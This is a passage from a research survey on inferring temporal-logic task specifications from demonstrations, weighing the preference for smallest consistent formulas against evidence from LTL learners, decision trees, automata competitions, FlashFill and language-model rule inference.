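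For each candidate formula, a planner searches for a way to satisfy it that is much more efficient than the demonstration. If one exists, the candidate can't be the whole task, because an efficient person would have taken that route. The learner then treats the route as a negative trace and tries again, increasing the formula size only when no candidate of the current size is left.

They tested this with two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of a robot arm serving a drink. The arm had to press a tap button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup at a safe angle after grasping it. The learner went through three formulas, all with 11 distinct subformulas:

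1. The first allowed the button and cup in either order, and required the safe angle only from the moment the arm reached the customer.
2. The second required the safe angle from the grasp onwards, but still allowed either order.
3. The third was the target.

Size couldn't distinguish these formulas, so the method relied entirely on the lower-cost routes to tell them apart. Size did help exclude an irrelevant hand-off region that both demonstrations passed through. Chou and colleagues say the formula left the region out partly because the size limit had no room for it. Passing through the region also didn't raise the cost, so there was no reason to treat it as necessary.

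The researchers added operators for "first one, then the other" and "from then on" to suit the task. With only standard operators, the target has 15 distinct subformulas, and the search would have had to rule out many more candidates before reaching it.

Efficient behaviour can also hide part of a task. In a simulation, a robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order. In one floor plan, the most efficient route passed the coffee machine before the goal, so the learner did not infer that this order was required. It did so from a demonstration in a second floor plan, where the robot had to double back.

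Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also assume that the demonstrator tends to act efficiently, but they compare a fixed set of candidates. They used six demonstrations in a grid world and mention no outside participants. As before, the task was to recharge, avoid lava and not recharge while wet. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping, but they still found that the full task explained the demonstrations best among eight candidates, including "true".

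They used no size prior in this comparison and ran no smallest-formula baseline. They leave the choice of prior open but consider it essential for avoiding overfitting. Their figures show how much it could matter. The demonstrations favour the full task over "eventually recharge" by a factor of e²², or about 3.6 billion. With standard operators, the full task can be written as

F recharge ∧ G ¬(lava ∨ (water ∧ (¬drying U recharge)))

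The formula for the full task has 13 nodes, compared with two for F recharge. Suppose a prior divides a formula's probability by 12 for each node, as it would if four propositions and eight operators all had equal code lengths. The 11 extra nodes then lower the full task's prior probability, relative to F recharge, by a factor of 12¹¹, or about 743 billion. After the six demonstrations, F recharge is still about 200 times as probable as the full task. Two more demonstrations, as informative as the average of these six, would make the full task more probable.

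The later search by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues uses a size prior over automata rather than temporal formulas. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) repeats their experiment with each task written as several small automata instead of a single large one. This changes which tasks count as simple, so the choice of notation matters when learning from demonstrations too.

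*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers millions of reward machines, compared with the 930 formulas in the 2017 study by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. It trains an agent on the inferred rewards and measures the agent's average reward over 100 episodes. However, a wrong machine can still lead to good behaviour in one environment.

### One example, a sentence and a few answers

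Gavran (2022), in *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods*, describes LTLTalk, a system developed with Eva Darulova and Rupak Majumdar and first published in 2020. The user guides a simulated robot through a task once and describes the task in a sentence. LTLTalk then does the following:

1. It labels every shorter prefix of the demonstration as negative, assuming that the user would have stopped earlier if that had been enough. It also labels versions in which the robot picks up fewer objects as negative.
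2. A solver finds five consistent formulas within a size limit. It favours short formulas and those that match words in the sentence.
3. LTLTalk shows the robot acting in a small world where two of the candidates disagree, and the user accepts or rejects the behaviour. This repeats until one candidate is left.

For "take one red item from 7,4", the candidates included taking any one item and taking every red item. The user rejected a run in which the robot took a green item, then accepted one in which it took one of two red items. Those two answers were enough to find the intended formula.

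The negative prefixes begin the same way as the full demonstration, so they also rule out formulas that depend only on the first moment. But the assumption behind them holds only for tasks with an end point. If the user wants the robot never to enter a hazard, every prefix of a good run is also good, so labelling those prefixes negative would be wrong. Gavran therefore limits the system to tasks that a finite run can complete.

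Gavran wrote ten test tasks and ran each five times, but reports no trial with outside users:

| Version | Runs that recovered the target, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 38 |
| Top candidate, without asking the user | 15 |
| Without the sentence | 9 |
| Without negative prefixes | 16 |

The full method asked 2.4 questions on average. The target was among the solver's first five candidates in 38 runs, and the method succeeded in the same number, so the questions were enough to identify the target whenever the solver had found it.

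The version without the sentence is the closest to a smallest-formula baseline, because its solver ranks candidates only by size. It did poorly even though the user still answered questions, and ties in size are a likely reason. When the robot picks up the only red circle at a location, at least six propositions become true at once, including "picked one red item", "picked every red item" and "picked one circle". Putting F in front of any of them gives a two-node formula that fits the demonstration. The user's sentence often shows which of these equally small formulas is intended.

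In one task, LTLTalk returned the wrong formula because it was shorter than the right one. The user wanted one item from each of two places, in either order. Any demonstration has to visit one place first, and the returned formula required that order. It had three nodes, while the target, F a ∧ F b, had five. It was shorter only because LTLTalk counts its "before" operator as one node. Written with standard operators, the same formula is F(a ∧ F b), which also has five nodes. With two demonstrations instead of one, LTLTalk recovered the target.

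The exhaustive version of Roy and Huang's 2026 learner extends this approach from five candidates to every rival formula up to a size limit. It was tested with a simulated teacher.

### Explanations as evidence

Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) argue in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* that a designer's explanation is a better way to choose between formulas than Occam's razor. Their example is the trace {p}; {p}; {p}, which fits G p, F p and p ∧ X p ∧ X X p. Occam's razor would select the single proposition p instead, because it also fits and is smaller. An explanation such as "the light must stay on" would indicate G p.

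An explanation can contain information that no finite trace can provide. Gupta and colleagues describe a sequence that alternates between q and p and then ends with several p's. The simplest description is that it ends with p, but a designer might say that the system eventually settles into p. The designer's version is written F G p, which on finite traces means only that p is true at the last moment. The two rules differ for a system that keeps running, and we can learn which one the designer meant only from the designer's explanation.

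Their tool, Janaka, gives the traces and the explanation to a language model, which proposes several formulas. If none fits the traces well enough, Janaka replaces parts of the best ones with blanks, and a solver fills these in to improve the fit. Janaka produced better formulas than the language model alone in 12 of 17 case studies using ChatGPT-4. That model is several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current models would do by themselves.

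A better fit doesn't guarantee the right meaning. In one example, the explanation was that a user who logs in always stays logged in until they log out or their session expires. The model proposed a formula beginning with F instead of G. Janaka changed it to

G(login → G(active ∨ expired ∨ logout))

Gupta and colleagues consider this formula a better match for both the explanation and the traces. However, it rejects a session in which someone logs in, uses the app and logs out, and then nothing happens. That session matches the explanation, but the formula requires at least one of the three propositions to be true at every moment after the login.

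### Whether people notice the error

Neider and Gavran preferred small formulas partly because they believed people understand them more easily. According to Gavran's more cautious thesis, people easily make mistakes when writing LTL, and users find formulas hard to inspect. LTLTalk shows users behaviour instead of formulas.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) used written surveys and think-aloud interviews to study the ways people misunderstand LTL. Both learners and researchers in fields such as formal methods and robotics made mistakes, most often when translating English into LTL. The study didn't measure the effect of formula length, but its questions used formulas with only a few operators, so short formulas can still be hard to understand.

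In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of rules in a related logic would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game. This is closer to what a user of a learned formula has to do. On average, participants were right only 45% of the time. They did worse on invalid rules than on valid ones, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. People who review a learned formula may therefore approve a bad one without realising it.

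Whether someone notices an error also depends on what kind of error it is:

| Learned rule | Error | Reading the formula | Watching a robot follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | No rule against hazards | Nothing on the page is wrong | Visible only if the robot enters a hazard |
| One item before the other | Unwanted order | Visible to someone who understands the operator | The robot still fetches both items |
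| Fork before spoon | Unwanted order | Visible as an extra requirement | The table still looks right |

Long formulas can make some errors easier to spot. Shah and colleagues noticed the unnecessary requirements in their air-combat formulas by reading them, which they could do because each formula was a list of familiar patterns. A smallest-formula learner is more likely to leave a requirement out, and to notice that error, the reader has to remember the missing requirement.

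No study described here compares the smallest consistent formula with what the demonstrators say they meant. Shah and colleagues and Chou and colleagues both recorded real people but judged the results against targets the researchers had written. Shah and colleagues could have asked their six participants whether putting the spoon down first was acceptable. The answers would have shown whether the fork rule was part of the task or just a habit.

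## What decision trees, automata and program synthesis show about minimality

The best way to test a preference for the smallest formula is to compare that formula with the larger ones that fit the same traces. Studies of temporal formulas rarely do this, but researchers have made similar comparisons for decision trees, automata and small computer programs, where the same preference has a longer history.

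### Building every decision tree that fits

A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no questions about it. In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) used a parallel computer to build every tree that fitted a small training set. They measured a tree's size by its number of questions.

The main target was the rule "X, Y and Z are all true, or A and B are both true". The five true-or-false features allow only 32 different examples. In each trial, the researchers drew 20 examples for training, built every tree consistent with them and tested the trees on the other 12. One could write the same examples as traces with a single moment and five propositions, so this is a small temporal learning problem with a different measure of size.

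A tree needs at least eight questions to express this target, because it has to repeat the questions about X, Y and Z on two branches. The researchers ran 1,000 trials and recorded the size of the smallest consistent tree in each:

| Questions in the smallest consistent tree | Trials | Size most likely to be the most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 300 | 5 |
| 5 | 351 | 5 |
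| 6 | 211 | 8 |
| 7 | 71 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

In 999 of the 1,000 trials, the smallest consistent tree had fewer questions than the target's eight, so it couldn't be the target. Knowing the target's size would not have helped much, because in the first 100 trials an average of 377 trees with eight questions fitted the training data, and only about 18 of them also classified every test example correctly.

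When two consistent trees differed in size, the smaller one was more likely to be the more accurate, but this depended on the sample. When the smallest tree had six questions, a random eight-question tree was more accurate than the smallest 56% of the time and equally accurate 21% of the time. When the smallest tree had five questions, larger trees of every size were more often worse than better.

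Murphy and Pazzani also trained on 31 of the 32 examples. Any tree with fewer than eight questions that fits those 31 must misclassify the last one, because a tree that classified all 32 correctly would express the target, which needs at least eight questions.

The results also depended on the target. When the target was just A, or A and B together, the smallest trees were the most accurate. Murphy studied this further in 1995. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (Webb, 1996) reports that a preference for small or large trees worked well when it matched the size of tree the target needed.

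Murphy and Pazzani suggest that Occam's razor may be a claim about which targets people are likely to encounter, but they still recommend simpler hypotheses to a learner that knows nothing about the target. Likewise, a preference for short temporal formulas suits a user who wants F goal much better than one who wants the eight-node robot rule. The accuracy figures transfer less well, because 20 examples out of 32 cover most of the possible cases, while a sample of traces covers almost none.

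### Enlarging a tree without changing its fit

Webb enlarged trees from C4.5, a standard program of the time, without changing how they classified any training example. This is possible because a tree also labels regions that contain no training examples.

In Webb's illustration, examples have two numerical features, A and B. C4.5 splits them once, labelling everything with A ≤ 5 positive and everything else negative. No training example has both A ≤ 5 and B > 5, so the positive label for that region rests only on the three examples with A ≤ 5, all positive. But all five examples with B > 5 are negative. Webb scores each label by (P + 1)/(T + 2), where P of the T relevant examples have that label. This gives 4/5 for positive and 6/7 for negative, so the modified program adds a split on B and relabels the region as negative.

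Webb tested this on 13 data sets, with 100 random splits of each. The changes typically made the trees about 50% larger. Webb compared the original and enlarged trees on each data set with and without C4.5's usual simplification step, making 26 comparisons. The enlarged trees were significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in two. The gains were at most 1.6 percentage points, and the two losses, both on the same data set, were about 0.05 points each.

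C4.5 doesn't search for the smallest consistent tree, so this result doesn't test such a tree directly. It does show that a learner can gain accuracy by using information other than size, in this case the labels of similar examples. Webb still sees practical reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, such as that they are easier to understand. This position is similar to the first of Domingos's two razors.

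Judging traces by their similarity would be risky for temporal rules. A robot that enters a hazard for one moment may produce a trace almost identical to a good run, yet the user wants the opposite label.

### Automata from random targets

Automata are closer to temporal formulas because they also classify whole sequences. A deterministic finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves between states, and accepts or rejects the sequence based on the state it ends in. Researchers usually measure its size by the number of states.

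*Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) describes a competition in which the targets were random automata with about 64 to 512 states. Participants received labelled strings of zeros and ones and had to label 1,800 new strings. The sparsest 64-state problem provided 1,521 of the 65,535 possible strings for training. A problem counted as solved at 99% accuracy, so a solution could still differ from the target.

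Participants solved nine of the twelve problems. The most successful method, Rodney Price's evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), starts with a large tree-shaped automaton that stores the training strings. It then repeatedly merges two states into one if this creates no conflict between labels. Every merge makes the automaton smaller, but an early mistake leads to more mistakes later, so EDSM first performs the merge that has passed the most label checks. Hugues Juillé, the other winner, solved the sparsest 64-state problem by adding a search over EDSM's first few merges.

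Small size was a useful sign of success. Lang and colleagues ran two versions of EDSM on 1,000 random problems with about 64 states. One reached 99% accuracy on 311 problems and the other on 379. Keeping the smaller of the two automata each time raised the number to 423. Guillaumier and Abela later scored sequences of merges by the size of the final automaton. Their search was considerably more likely than EDSM to find a low-error automaton or the exact target.

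Random targets are unusually favourable to this preference. On the sparsest problems, EDSM's automata typically misclassified about half of all new strings, so labelling a few random strings would have shown they were wrong. The looser robot rule, by contrast, could stay consistent with hundreds of labelled runs.

### Automata that resemble software

A later competition, StaMinA, used 100 targets designed to resemble software, each with about 50 states and up to 50 kinds of event. *STAMINA* (Walkinshaw, Lambeau and colleagues, 2012) reports that many of the submitted techniques substantially improved on the state of the art. For the hardest problems, participants received only an eighth of the original training data. Guessing would score about 50% on these problems. EDSM scored 52%, and the winning program, DFASAT, scored 95%.

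Heule and Verwer's *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers* says that the usual preference for the smallest automaton is unsuited to software. States in a software model often allow completely different events. For example, a program may have to open a file before it can read or close it. If no negative trace shows the program reading an unopened file, a learner can merge the "unopened" and "open" states. The merged automaton is smaller and still fits the traces, but it allows the program to read a file before opening it. A smallest-formula learner likewise drops untested requirements, because the smaller formula still fits the traces.

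DFASAT made three main changes:

1. It favoured merges between states that allow similar events, and forbade merges that would add new events to a state it had already settled on.
2. Once merging had made the problem small enough, it used a SAT solver to find a smallest automaton that kept the structure found so far.
3. It repeated this with some randomness to produce about 100 small automata, and accepted a new trace if at least 10% of them did.

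Voting helped because the data were too sparse to identify one automaton. On almost all the problems with reduced training data, no single automaton reached the required 99%, but the combined vote sometimes did. For two-event problems, a simple majority worked better than the 10% threshold.

Heule and Verwer considered it unlikely that even their best-scoring automaton was the target. The sizes of DFASAT's automata support this. Its merging stage ended with between 30 and 130 states, depending on the problem, and the final automaton usually had at most six more. Since the targets had about 50 states and fit the data, an automaton with far fewer states can't be the target, and one with far more can't be the smallest consistent automaton. The competition therefore didn't test how well the smallest consistent automaton would have done.

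Chirov's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Chaining Heuristic and Exact Methods for DFA Identification*, isolates the effect of size more directly. Chirov ran EDSM on 20 StaMinA training sets, with and without a SAT solver to shrink the result. The solver removed 2.2 states on average but didn't consistently improve accuracy. The thesis breaks down the accuracy changes in two ways, which should give the same overall average but instead imply about +1.0 and −0.1 percentage points. Both are small compared with the variation between repeated runs on one data set, which was up to ten points.

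A temporal learner could also keep several consistent formulas and take a vote among them. This might classify traces well, but it wouldn't give the user a single rule to read or pass to a planner.

Counting states also ranks rules differently from counting formula nodes. In the hazard example, F goal is one node smaller than G ¬hazard, but both need two states as automata. A learner that minimised states would still need the idle run to choose between them.

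### From small programs to learned rankings

FlashFill, a feature introduced in Excel 2013, writes small text-editing programs from examples. A user types the desired result for one row of a spreadsheet, and FlashFill tries to fill in the rest. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) studies how to choose among the huge number of programs that fit the examples.

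Suppose a user turns "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". FlashFill finds more than ten million programs that do this. Some treat the "r" in "Mr." as fixed text, while others copy it from the end of "Roger", which would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon". The learner could treat single letters as fixed text, but that fails when another user turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", because "Louis Johnson" would then become "M.Johnson".

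FlashFill originally ranked programs by handwritten rules that favoured small, simple programs. Programs that joined fewer pieces of text ranked higher, as did those that located text by a pattern rather than a fixed position. Singh and Gulwani replaced these rules with a ranking learned from tasks with known correct results. Each program's score is a weighted sum of features, which still include the number of pieces joined, as well as the length of the copied text and how common a pattern is. Training adjusts the weights so that, as often as possible, at least one correct program ranks above all the incorrect ones.

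They tested both rankings on 175 real tasks with five examples each, using about 30% of the tasks for training. The averages below are over ten random splits, and the counts are from one split with 123 test tasks:

| Result | Small and simple first | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average examples needed | 4.17 | 1.49 |
| Tasks learned from one example | 0 | 91 |
| Tasks learned from at most two examples | 18 | 110 |
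| Tasks that needed all five examples | 72 | 4 |

This is the clearest practical gain from giving up a general preference for small programs. The languages were the same, so the improvement came from choosing better among programs that already fitted the examples. A task counted as learned when the program gave the right outputs for its five examples. This is a weaker standard than recovering the intended task, though a user filling a spreadsheet column usually needs only the right outputs.

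A temporal learner could use the same method. Its traces would then need to rule out only the wrong formulas that rank above the target, rather than all the shorter ones. The PAC error guarantee can still hold, provided the weights are fixed before the learner sees the traces.

The difficulty is finding the training data. Singh and Gulwani had tasks from Excel's product team and from help forums, where ordinary users had described what they wanted. A temporal learner would need a similar collection of formulas that express what people wanted. If it trained on benchmark formulas instead, it might learn which rules researchers like to test. Spreadsheet users can also spot a wrong name in the next row, but a wrong temporal formula may give the right answer for hundreds of runs.

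### The rules that language models infer

Recent tests of language models use puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles' designers assume that a simple combination of basic ideas, such as objects and counting, describes the examples better than a complicated one.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to produce the grids for 480 puzzles and state their rules. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a collection built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Given the grids as text, OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for up to 77% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, who saw images. But the best models' rules captured the intended idea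 considerably less often than people's did.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The text version represents each colour by an arbitrary number, so the model could use an order among the colours that the designers never intended.

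Gemini's rule is longer than the intended one, at least in English, so this error differs from the typical failure of a smallest-formula learner. A stronger preference for simplicity might have helped. The closest parallel among temporal formulas is the learned rule about available stacks, which also relied on a recorded detail that was not part of the task.

The models in that study are now more than a year old. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent open-weight models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some failures may come from rules that fitted the three examples by accident, and others from mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that always knew the rule but made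 a mistake on 5% of grids would solve all ten only about 60% of the time.

Neither study compares a model's rule with the simplest one that fits the examples. Temporal formulas would suit such a test well because a program can check whether two formulas are equivalent, whereas Beger and colleagues had to judge by hand whether each rule matched the intended idea. Researchers could give a model labelled traces and count how often it returned the target, a smallest consistent formula, or something else.
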